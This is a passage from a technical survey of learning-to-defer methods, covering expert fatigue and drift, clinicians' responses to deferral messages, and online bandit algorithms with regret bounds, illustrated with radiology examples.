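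They suggest choosing $\Gamma$ by hiding a recorded fact, such as the patient's age, and measuring how far the estimated odds of treatment move. If hiding age shifts the odds by a factor of up to 1.5, then setting $\Gamma=1.5$ means assuming that the unrecorded facts matter no more than age. This makes $\Gamma$ easier to interpret but does not show that the chosen value is right. A hospital could find out more directly by letting the algorithm treat a random sample of patients. In the example, those patients' average outcome would be close to −1.0 if the doctor had been detecting the trait, and close to −1.6 if the doctor had been tossing a coin.

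## Experts whose accuracy changes over time

Gao and Yin's guarantee, like most results on deferral, assumes that an expert's past answers predict future ones. But people's accuracy can change within hours. In a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Lower specificity doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy overall, since readers who raise more alarms may also catch more cancers.

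*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, cites this study and adds evidence from a much easier task. The CIFAR-10H dataset records the answers of 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 photographs in one session. The accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second, and nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply within a short session, but in this task it did so for fewer than 1% of workers.

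### When drift should change who decides

For a drifting expert, the optimal rule uses the expert's current accuracy and defers when $a_t(x)\geq\max_k\eta_k(x)$. The right-hand side has no time index because Mou and colleagues assume that the task stays the same while the expert changes. Drift changes the optimal decision only when it reverses this comparison, so a rule that ignores time loses no accuracy until then. On film A, the reversal happens when tiredness lowers the radiologist's accuracy from 0.90 to below the model's 0.80.

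### Giving the rule a sense of time

Mou and colleagues developed two versions of a time-aware deferral rule. The simpler one has a separate "defer" score for each step of a session, so it can learn that the expert is usually worse at step 40 than at step 10. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next and computes the "defer" score at each step from that memory, the current case and whether the expert's last known answer was right. Both versions train on the softmax surrogate, summed over the steps of the session.

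During training, the recurrent network receives feedback for every case on whether the expert was right. In use, it receives this feedback only for deferred cases and keeps the last result between deferrals.

Training requires an expert's answer for every training photograph, but CIFAR-10H has annotators' answers only for the test photographs. Mou and colleagues therefore simulated three experts based on real annotators whose accuracy had changed over time. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004's accuracy fell to about 15 per cent around photographs 100 to 120 and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Each simulated expert's accuracy follows one annotator's curve, compressed to 50 steps, and does not depend on how hard a photograph is.

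The table gives system accuracy in per cent. The time-blind rule is the ordinary softmax surrogate, trained on the answers from all steps together.

| Deferral rule | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-blind | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| One "defer" score per step | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Recurrent | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent, feedback every 10 steps | 93.49 | 93.64 | 94.84 |
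| Recurrent, no feedback | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |

The last row shows that the expert's recent record contributes little to the recurrent rule's advantage. Without any feedback, the rule keeps 2.96 of its 3.32 points of advantage for annotator 454 and nearly all of it for the other two. Most of the advantage comes from a timetable the rule learned in training.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers in their original order. The recurrent rule beat the time-blind rule by 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 6.0) and by 1.8 points for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3). For annotator 54 the gain was 0.8 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.3 to 1.9).

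The gains persist in the replay when some photographs are harder for the annotator than others. However, the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the rule in effect had advance information about when annotator 1004 would lapse. The replay therefore does not show that the system could have predicted the drift. Data from a second session with the same people would be a fairer test.

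### When the expert departs from the timetable

Feedback matters more when the expert's accuracy changes unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps without retraining the rule. On those steps, feedback added 0.58 points for annotator 454 and 0.39 for annotator 1004, compared with 0.37 and 0.03 on the same steps without the drop. Feedback recovered only part of the loss, and the recurrent rule's lead over the time-blind rule for annotator 1004 still shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points.

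Late feedback reduced the gain more than incorrect or missing feedback did. With annotator 454 on the usual curve, the gain fell from 0.36 points to 0.15 when feedback arrived only every ten steps. It fell to 0.27 when 30 per cent of the results were flipped at random, and to 0.25 when three quarters were hidden. Random mistakes can average out, but an old result describes an expert who may have changed since.

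In another test, the session ran ten steps longer than any in training. The recurrent rule did 1.6 points worse than the time-blind rule if annotator 54 was ten points less accurate than at step 50, and 0.5 points worse if annotator 1004 was ten points more accurate. The version with one score per step reused its last score and stayed ahead of the time-blind rule in every case.

### A simulated radiologist's week

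For CheXpert, Mou and colleagues based the pattern of drift on a study of radiology residents. Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) compared 117,402 of the residents' preliminary reports with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions became less similar over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that was weaker later in the week.

Mou and colleagues rescaled the curve to between 0.695 and 0.885, the range of balanced accuracy of three individual radiologists on CheXpert, because report similarity is not diagnostic accuracy. On that scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they doubled the differences between days and multiplied the swings within each day by six, or by three for a second curve from an emergency department. The final curve for the general group runs from 0.5, equivalent to guessing, to 1.0.

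The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random film with a finding scores higher than a random film without it. For the general group, average AUROC over 14 findings rose from 0.792 with the time-blind rule to 0.837 with one "defer" score per step and 0.836 with the recurrent rule. For the emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively. These figures come from separate models for each weekday. A single recurrent model for the whole week scored slightly lower, at 0.830 for the general group and 0.795 for the emergency department.

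Mou and colleagues describe this as a stress test. It shows that their method can follow an expert whose accuracy swings between chance and perfect, but not that a hospital would benefit, because the drift at its original scale had no effect on routing. Their tests on abusive Twitter posts call for the same caution because they used invented accuracy curves. When the expert's accuracy fell from 100 to 55 per cent over ten posts, the recurrent rule scored 1.35 points higher than the time-blind rule.

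### Fatigue that deferral causes

In all these simulations, the expert tires on schedule no matter how many cases the system defers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume instead that only deferred cases tire the expert. Let $\rho$ be the number of cases the expert has handled in the session. It increases by one with each deferral and stays the same when the model decides. The expert's accuracy is

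$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \text{if }\rho\leq\rho_1,\\[8pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_2)}} & \text{if }\rho>\rho_1.\end{cases}$$

The first line describes a warm-up, in which accuracy rises from $w_0$ to a peak after $\rho_1$ cases. The second describes a decline towards a floor, $w_{\text{base}}$, with its midpoint at $\rho_2$ cases and a steepness of $k$. In one example, a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 0.90 and peaks at 1.00 after five cases, then falls to 0.85 after 38 cases and 0.73 after 60.

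If deferral tires the expert, comparing the expert's accuracy with the model's one case at a time is no longer optimal. Suppose a radiologist is right 90 per cent of the time on the first film they read and 70 per cent of the time on the second. The model is right 85 per cent of the time on today's first film and 60 per cent of the time on the next. Comparing accuracies film by film sends both to the radiologist, with an expected 1.60 correct answers. Leaving the first film to the model and sending the radiologist only the second raises the expected number to 1.75.

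The general condition follows from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a session. Let $V(\rho)$ be the number of correct answers to expect from the remaining cases, under the best possible routing, if the expert has already handled $\rho$ cases. Without a quota, the system should defer the current case when

$$w(\rho)-p\;\geq\;V(\rho)-V(\rho+1),$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy on the case. The right-hand side is the number of future correct answers lost by tiring the expert a little more. It plays the same role as the consultation cost $c$, but it changes during the session and can be negative while the expert is still warming up.

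Zhang and colleagues train the deferral policy by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, rather than calculating $V$ exactly. They treat the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later ones. The state consists of the current case and $\rho$, and the system earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The constraint keeps the share of deferred cases between two limits, such as 0.55 and 0.65 for a coverage of about 40 per cent. During training, a penalty grows whenever this share is outside the limits.

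Each simulated session uses a new fatigue curve drawn from a range, so the policy does not need to fit a curve to each person. But its inputs do not include whether the expert's answers were right, so it treats someone who tires quickly the same as someone who tires slowly, as long as their workloads are the same.

### Benchmark results and a clinical curve

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, their method scored 74.0 per cent, compared with 71.0 for the best of four earlier methods. Its lead was 0.9 points on colon tissue images, 1.1 on photographs sorted by emotion and 1.5 on microscope images of mouse bone. The next table shows how the lead on CIFAR-100 varies with the fatigue pattern. "Known" means that training used the same pattern as the test, and "new" means that it used the general range of curves.

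| Fatigue pattern | Best earlier method, known | Fatigue-aware, known | Best earlier method, new | Fatigue-aware, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

With known patterns, the lead grows from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue becomes more severe. Part of this may be because the earlier methods required an expert answer for every training case. They were therefore trained on answers from experts who had worked through whole sessions, but tested with experts who had handled only the deferred cases.

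Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memory alone explains the gain. They gave an ordinary one-stage method the same kind of sequence network and an estimate of the expert's workload. These additions helped when the system deferred few cases but hurt when it deferred many. The full method beat this modified one-stage method at every level of coverage.

To check their method against clinical data, Zhang and colleagues simulated an expert whose performance declined as radiologists' did in a 1997 mammography study by Cowley and Gale. In that study, recall, the share of cancers the radiologists found, fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 consecutive readings. The method again came first when tested with this simulated expert on the colon tissue images. But no radiologist took part in the test, and the clinical decline of 12 points is small compared with the declines in the benchmark. The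 benchmark's simulated experts lose between 20 and 70 points from peak to low, depending on the dataset and the random draw.

The model also treats every case as equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A system that defers the hardest films may tire a radiologist faster than these curves indicate, because the curves come from people who read a normal mix of films.

### Clock or workload

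The right deferral rule depends on whether an expert's accuracy changes with time or with workload. If a radiologist gets worse towards noon regardless of how many films they have read, the system can make each decision separately, using the accuracy expected at that hour. If every reading tires the radiologist, each deferral affects their accuracy on later films, so the system has to reserve them for the films that need them most.

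A wrong model of how an expert's accuracy changes can lead a system to defer too rarely or too often. A rule based on time of day may stop deferring in the afternoon to a radiologist who has read only three films and is still fresh. A rule based on workload may keep deferring to a tired radiologist if it counts only deferred films and leaves out other work, such as a ward round and 40 scans read for another department.

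Most available data do not separate the effect of time spent working on an expert's accuracy from the effect of the number of cases judged. The CIFAR-10H annotators labelled every photograph in their session, and Cowley and Gale's radiologists read continuously, so workload rose with time in both datasets. When a deferral system handles half the cases, experts judge fewer cases in the same time, and neither dataset shows whether their accuracy will depend on the time or the workload. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies the number of cases people receive while keeping the hours the same.

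### How people respond to a deferral notice

Deferral can change an expert's answers even on the first case. An expert may read a case differently when they know that a model deferred it, and the training records usually come from experts who knew nothing about the model.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each participant saw 80 photographs, all of which a model had deferred. For a quarter of the photographs, participants received no information about the model, and for another quarter they learned only that it had deferred. The rest came with the model's prediction, either alone or with the deferral notice.

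Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time without any information and 61.9 per cent with the deferral notice alone. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice may have made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent on average. The researchers deliberately chose photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them. On the photographs the model got wrong, accuracy was 41.9 per cent when participants saw only the prediction and about 51 per cent otherwise.

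A later study found that a model's deferral increased clinicians' false negatives. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which are treated differently. Every clinician judged three cases unaided and then six with a model's help. The model showed all its predictions to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it hid its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

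The table gives results for the conditions on which the model's predictions were wrong or hidden.

| Measure | Unaided | Wrong prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, about the same share as when they saw a wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not. The predictions still on display may also have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions.

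The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. The comparison between the two groups with a model does not have this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

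Bondi and colleagues' participants answered one question per photograph, while Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and a deferral message for others, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. Both results mean that $a(x)$ should describe the expert's accuracy under the display that the deployed system will use. Suppose a clinician is estimated to be right 62 per cent of the time from unaided readings, but is right only 55 per cent of the time after a deferral message. The system will then wrongly defer cases on which the model is right 58 per cent of the time. Collecting the training answers under the deployed display would avoid this error.

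### Experts the system has never met

A new colleague is an extreme case of a changed expert, because the system's records are about somebody else. Tailor and colleagues (2024) address this with *Learning to Defer to a Population*, the method that Ramgolam and colleagues adapted for scarce data. Its "defer" score, $g_\perp(x,\psi_e)$, depends on the case $x$ and on a summary $\psi_e$ of a small set of answers by expert $e$. The training loss is otherwise the softmax surrogate, and training uses many different experts as $e$. The trained system can adjust to a new person without retraining.

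The summary does not depend on the order of the answers, so an expert who got the first ten cases right and the last ten wrong looks the same as one who alternated between right and wrong. This kind of method can adapt to a new person, but it cannot detect from the same answers that the person is getting tired. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it did little better than the one-stage method on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on the other three datasets.

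Methods of this kind can also fail when a new expert differs from all the experts the network was trained on. Suppose every radiologist in the training population reads pneumonia well and fractures badly. The network may learn to defer possible pneumonia cases to any expert, including a newcomer who reads fractures well and pneumonia badly. In *Identity-Free Deferral for Unseen Experts*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to networks that give each class a fixed input position, which lets them learn shortcuts tied to particular classes.

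Their alternative withholds the class names from the deferral rule. It first estimates the expert's skill on each class from the small set of answers. For each case, it then gives the rule quantities such as the model's confidence in its top-ranked class and the expert's estimated skill on that class. The rule can therefore learn to defer when the model is unsure of its top answer and the expert is good at that class, whichever class it is. Strong and colleagues prove that renumbering the classes does not change the decision. Their method improved results with unseen experts on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, which contains real people's answers, and the gains extended to experts unlike those in training.

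Estimating an expert's skill in each class requires enough of the expert's answers per class. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), by the same researchers, reports relative improvements of up to 28 per cent with unseen experts on medical images, which have few classes. When Zhang and colleagues ran that earlier method on CIFAR-100, it scored 66.3 per cent, the lowest of the five methods. They attribute this to its counts of correct answers, which become too sparse with a hundred classes.

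### Noticing that an expert has recovered

A system learns about an expert only from the cases it defers, so it may never correct an underestimate of the expert's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 80 per cent of films and the radiologist is normally right on 90 per cent. If the system overrates a tired radiologist, it keeps deferring, records the errors and lowers its estimate. But if a bad week brings the estimate down to 60 per cent, the system stops deferring. The radiologist may be back at 90 per cent the following Monday, but the system gets no new readings to show this, so it stays at 80 per cent accuracy indefinitely.

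A learned timetable can handle predictable recoveries. If radiologists in the training data improved after lunch, Mou and colleagues' rule will start deferring again after lunch without any new evidence. The rule cannot predict a recovery that follows no schedule, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the expert never recovers during a session, so their policy cannot account for a radiologist's two-hour break.

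Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build such occasional deferrals into the rule. With probability $\gamma$, the system picks at random from all the labels and available experts. Otherwise, it takes the option that currently looks best. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. In the pneumonia task, $\gamma=0.06$ would send 2 per cent of films to the radiologist at random and give another 4 per cent a randomly chosen diagnosis, so a hospital would have to restrict the random choices to deferral.

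At 100 films a day, a 2 per cent rate gives two test readings a day, or ten in five days. A radiologist who has returned to 90 per cent accuracy gets at least nine of those ten right 74 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for one who is still at 60 per cent. Ten readings are therefore fairly informative, and they lead to about two extra errors if the radiologist has not recovered. Testing at this rate is fast enough to detect that a radiologist has recovered after a bad month, but far too slow to follow fatigue within a shift.

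Another approach is to infer an absent expert's condition from other evidence. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, do this for numerical forecasts, such as electricity demand. Their model learns from an archive how the experts' forecasts move together. When the system consults expert $k$, the forecast also updates its expectation for an expert $\ell$ whom it did not consult:

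$$\mu_\ell^{\text{new}}=\mu_\ell+\frac{\sigma_{\ell k}}{\sigma_{kk}}\,(d_k-\mu_k).$$

Here $d_k$ measures how far expert $k$'s forecast departs from a reference forecast, and $\sigma_{kk}$ is the variance of $d_k$. The system expected departures of $\mu_k$ and $\mu_\ell$ from the two experts, and $\sigma_{\ell k}$ is the covariance between their departures. If the departures have a correlation of 0.7, consulting one expert removes about half of the variance in the system's prediction for the other. On three real datasets, this method had a lower average cost than eight alternatives that learn only from the results of their own choices.

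The method depends on experts changing for shared reasons, as when a shift in demand makes several forecasters less accurate at once. If one radiologist's accuracy recovers after a good night's sleep, the covariance with colleagues' readings is zero, so the formula leaves the old estimate unchanged. The system can detect the recovery only by sending that radiologist a film. The method also receives the true value after every forecast, whether or not it consulted an expert, but hospitals often cannot obtain the equivalent for every case.

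## Rules that keep learning while in use

Methods for drifting experts rely on assumptions about how people change, such as a timetable, a fatigue curve or a correlation between forecasters. Online learning, in which a system decides cases one at a time and updates as it goes, needs no such assumption. It guarantees that the system will make only slightly more errors than the best single option would have made on the same cases, even if the experts are tired, biased or hostile.

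Those extra errors are the regret. Suppose a hospital has $N$ options, a model and $N-1$ radiologists, and $T$ films arrive. Let $\ell_{t,i}$ be 1 if option $i$ is wrong on film $t$ and 0 if it is right, and let $I_t$ be the option that the system picks. Then

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,I_t}-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

The second sum counts the errors of the option that turns out, after all $T$ films, to have been the best.

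### The multiplicative-weights update

The Hedge algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights, gives every option a weight, starting at 1. For each film it picks an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Once the true diagnosis arrives, it updates every weight:

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,i}}.$$

With five options and 10,000 films, the best learning rate $\eta$ is about 0.036, so each error reduces an option's weight by about 3.5 per cent. An option with 100 more errors than another has about one thirty-sixth of the other's weight.

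The choice must be random. If an adversary could predict it, they could make only the chosen option wrong on each film. The system would then make 10,000 errors, while at least one of the five options would make 2,000 or fewer.

A short argument bounds the regret. Let $L^*$ be the number of errors the best option makes and $q_t$ the probability that the system errs on film $t$. The final total weight is at least the best option's weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. The total starts at $N$, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that film $t$ multiplies it by at most $e^{-\eta q_t+\eta^2/8}$. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

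$$\sum_t q_t-L^*\;\leq\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, a bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) attributes to Freund and Schapire. For 10,000 films and five options, the bound is about 90 extra errors, or 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. For a million films, it is about 900 errors, or less than 0.1 points. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ growth rate in the worst case, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), although regret is often much lower on easier sequences.

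### Feedback from the chosen option only

Hedge requires feedback on whether every option was right on every film. In the example, four radiologists would have to read each film, which defeats the purpose of deferral. With partial (bandit) feedback, the system receives feedback only on whether the option it picked was right.

The Exp3 algorithm fills the gaps with estimates. If it picks option $i$ with probability $p_{t,i}$, it records $\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i}$ for that option and 0 for the others. An error by an option that had a 10 per cent chance of being picked therefore counts as ten, which makes up for the nine films in ten on which the system did not test it. These estimates are correct on average but noisy. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves a higher bound of $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$ on the expected number of extra errors relative to any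 one option. In the example, that is about 401 errors, or four percentage points.

Many deferral systems receive something in between. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that also learns to correct its experts' answers, and assumes that the true outcome becomes known in every case. The system can then score its own model even on cases it deferred, and lacks information only about the experts it did not consult. Other systems learn the outcome only for deferred cases, so they cannot check the answers their model gives alone.

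### Why the model provides a floor

Because the model is one of the options, the best option cannot make more errors than the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 1,500 of the 10,000 films. Hedge's expected number of errors is then at most 1,590 and Exp3's at most 1,901, even if all four radiologists are wrong on every film. Expected accuracy is therefore at least 84.1 per cent with full feedback (Hedge) and 81.0 per cent with partial feedback (Exp3), compared with 85 per cent for the model alone.

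The floor takes time to become useful. With partial feedback, the bound takes about 161,000 films to fall to one percentage point, which is more than four years at 100 films a day.

These five options are also very crude, because each uses the same reader for every film. A better set would consist of complete deferral rules, each of which selects a reader based on the film. With 1,000 such rules instead of five options, the bound under full feedback would rise only from 90 to 186 errors, but Exp3's bound would be about 11,750 errors, more than the number of films.

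Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, avoid this problem by using the fact that many rules make the same choice on any given film, so one outcome provides information about all of them. If there are $K$ possible answers and $N_1$ rules, their regret bound for learning to defer is

$$\sqrt{8T(K+1)\ln N_1}.$$

The extra 1 stands for the decision to defer. With two answers, 1,000 rules and 10,000 films, the bound is about 1,290 errors. They note that a better constant would halve it.

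This result assumes that the human follows a fixed way of deciding and that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Bordt and von Luxburg also consider machines that give a human more general advice. If the human has private information, or the machine cannot predict how the human will use its advice, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{TN_1}$. The machine may then have to try its rules almost one by one. Deferral is easier because the machine can send only $K+1$ messages and the response to each is fixed.

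They also warn that random experiments on live cases are highly problematic in fields such as medicine. Developers can often experiment only at certain stages, such as during a controlled study before deployment.

### Experts who come and go

Dang and colleagues allow both the experts' accuracy and their availability to vary. Their algorithm, which includes the random choices described in the previous section, learns a linear score for each label and each expert. It receives feedback only on the option it picks. They prove that its expected regret is at most of order

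$$\big(BN^{3/2}\rho+1\big)\,T^{2/3},$$

where $N$ now counts labels and experts together, $B$ limits the size of the score weights and $\rho$ limits the size of the inputs. With two labels, three experts, $B=5$ and the smallest possible $\rho$, this expression is larger than the number of films until $T$ reaches about 184,000, even without the constant that the order notation hides. The proof also uses a high rate of random choice, which would affect about 690 of the first 10,000 films.

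The guarantee requires that the inputs, costs and availability do not respond to the system's choices, though they may otherwise vary in any way over time. It also requires a single linear rule that minimises the expected surrogate loss on every film. If the experts drift, that rule must remain optimal throughout, which is possible, for example, if the time of day is one of its inputs. When no such rule exists, the bound gains an extra term that need not shrink relative to $T$. The floor at the model's accuracy also requires the model to be one of the linear rules under comparison.

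Dang and colleagues prove a faster rate, of order $\sqrt T$, under a "concentrated-score" condition that excludes any useful expert. Each label's score is its probability of being correct, and each expert's score is 1 minus the expected cost of consulting them. The condition requires the best option to have at least $1-1/\sqrt T$ of the total score. The label scores add up to 1 and no expert can score more than 1, so an expert can never have more than half the total. The condition can therefore be met only if the best option is a label and the experts' scores are close to zero. With 10,000 films, the scores of all available experts together could not exceed about 0.01. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as theoretical and do not claim that their experiments meet it.

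The main drift experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories. At first, each of three simulated experts was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two. During the run, the first expert's strengths moved gradually from categories 1 and 2 to categories 3 and 4, the other two experts' strengths changed similarly, and each expert's availability varied at random. The system's accuracy rose during the run, and the experts it chose were usually right on the articles it sent them. This suggests that the method can follow gradual changes, but the experiment used a different update from the one in the theorems and did not include a comparison with a rule frozen after training.

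Dang and colleagues tested a learned deferral system on human annotations, keeping the experts fixed. They divided CIFAR-10H annotators into three groups and added noise, so that each group was right on about 44 per cent of images. On degraded photographs, the learned system scored 65.2 per cent and deferred about 95 per cent of the images. A rule that deferred when the model's confidence was below 0.5 scored 61.5 per cent and deferred 55 per cent. Because this rule chose among the three groups at random, the test mainly shows the value of choosing the right expert.

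### Queues and late answers

Deferring a case to a busy expert delays the answer and lengthens the wait for later cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes this congestion in the decision. A wrong answer from the language model costs $c_e$, and deferring a query when $b$ others are waiting costs $M(b)$, which covers the consultation and the expected extra waiting. The best rule defers when the language model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

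$$\tau(b)=1-\frac{M(b)}{c_e}.$$

In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a consultation and 0.03 per query for each round of waiting. The experts had a 35 per cent chance of completing a review in each round. With these values, the threshold is at most 0.69 and falls as the queue grows. If the experts answered immediately, it would be 0.75.

Because only deferred queries produce labels, a rule that relies on the average accuracy observed at each confidence level can keep a wrong estimate indefinitely. Suppose the model's true accuracy at some confidence level is 0.60, low enough that the system should defer when the queue is empty. There is a 22 per cent chance that the first three reviewed answers are all right, giving an observed average of 1. The system then stops deferring at that level, so it gets no new labels to correct the estimate.

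*To Defer or Not to Defer?* introduces KL-PBD, an algorithm that avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. With 100,000 queries and a threshold of 0.69, the model would need 39 correct answers in a row before the system relied on it. For $K$ confidence levels, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case, and as $K\log T$ when every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the relevant thresholds. Lower bounds show that these rates are close to the best possible.

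In simulations with medical exam questions, the language model's confidence was a poor indicator of its accuracy. A rule that assumed this confidence was accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious variant of KL-PBD. On two sets of mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, the same rule was competitive with the original KL-PBD.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a similar queue for social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts each. The paper's rule sends a post for review when the expected loss from relying on the model outweighs the congestion the review would add, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. The rule also reserves one priority place for a post whose type the model cannot yet classify confidently. Otherwise, it would count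 only a review's effect on the current post and leave out how the label improves decisions about later ones.

A fixed budget is a simpler way to represent scarce expertise. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) limits the total number of consultations, and its system also receives feedback when the model answers.

Both queueing studies assume the human reviewer is always right. If reviewers were right only 85 per cent of the time, the expected loss from a deferral in the language-model example would be 0.40 even without a queue, made up of the 0.25 fee and 0.15 from reviewer errors. The correct threshold would then be 0.60 instead of 0.75. The system would therefore defer too often, and it could not detect this from its feedback because it treats the reviewer's answer as the truth.

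### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Hedge's regret bound requires no assumptions about the experts, but it requires true outcomes. If $M$ of the recorded outcomes are false, each can change any option's error count by at most 1, so the system may make up to $M$ more errors than recorded, and the best option may make up to $M$ fewer. The bound on true regret is therefore $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}+2M$. With 100 false outcomes among 10,000, the bound rises from 90 to 290 errors.

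Random mistakes do less damage. In a task with two answers, flipping each outcome independently with a probability of 20 per cent multiplies the difference between any two options' error rates by 0.6, as in the earlier section on label noise. Dividing 90 by 0.6 gives a bound of about 150 errors, even though about 2,000 outcomes are false.

In a closed pipeline, where one radiologist supplies every reference label, the regret guarantee can become useless. Hedge shifts its weight to that radiologist, and regret on the recorded outcomes stays low even if the system's true accuracy is far below the model's.

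### Changing experts and small groups

Regret compares the system with the best fixed option, which may be a weak standard when experts' accuracy changes. Suppose radiologist A is right on 95 per cent of the first 5,000 films and 55 per cent of the next 5,000, and radiologist B has the opposite pattern. Both average 75 per cent, so the best fixed option is a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. With these three options and full feedback, Hedge guarantees an expected accuracy of at least 79.3 per cent, but switching from A to B halfway through would give 95 per cent.

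The comparison has to be limited in some way. Dang and colleagues point out that if labels are random, a comparator free to choose a new rule for every case can match each label after the fact, so no algorithm can compete with it.

Low regret can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 films show children. A radiologist is right on 95 per cent of the adult films and 10 per cent of the children's, while the model is right on 85 per cent of both. The radiologist is more accurate overall, so a system that sends them every film has zero regret relative to the model and the radiologist, yet 90 children's films are misread. Including rules that treat children separately in the comparison would help, but under a bound of 90 extra errors, almost all of those errors could still fall on the 100 children.

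*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) describes a remedy. The system adds a copy of each option that is active only for members of the group. It can then keep regret within the group to about $\sqrt{T_g\ln N}$, where $T_g$ is the number of cases in the group and $N$ is the number of options including copies, while preserving the overall guarantee. With five options and five copies, this is about 15 extra errors on the 100 children's films, ignoring constants, which is still a lot. Someone also has to specify the group beforehand.

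### Experts who react to the rule

Regret is calculated from the answers the experts gave, but a different deferral rule might have led them to give different answers. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95 per cent of films as long as every film is deferred to them, but loses interest and drops permanently to 70 per cent once the system uses the model for a film instead. The model is right on 80 per cent. A learning system has to try both options, so the radiologist's accuracy soon drops and the system settles on the model. Its regret is close to zero because the model was the best option given the answers the radiologist gave, even though deferring every film from the start would have scored 95 per cent.

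*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret to capture this loss, comparing the system's results with those it would have had if it had used another option from the beginning. The paper proves that with partial feedback, no algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret will shrink towards zero if the adversary can remember everything the system has done. Always deferring would work with this radiologist but fail with one who stops trying after the first deferral.

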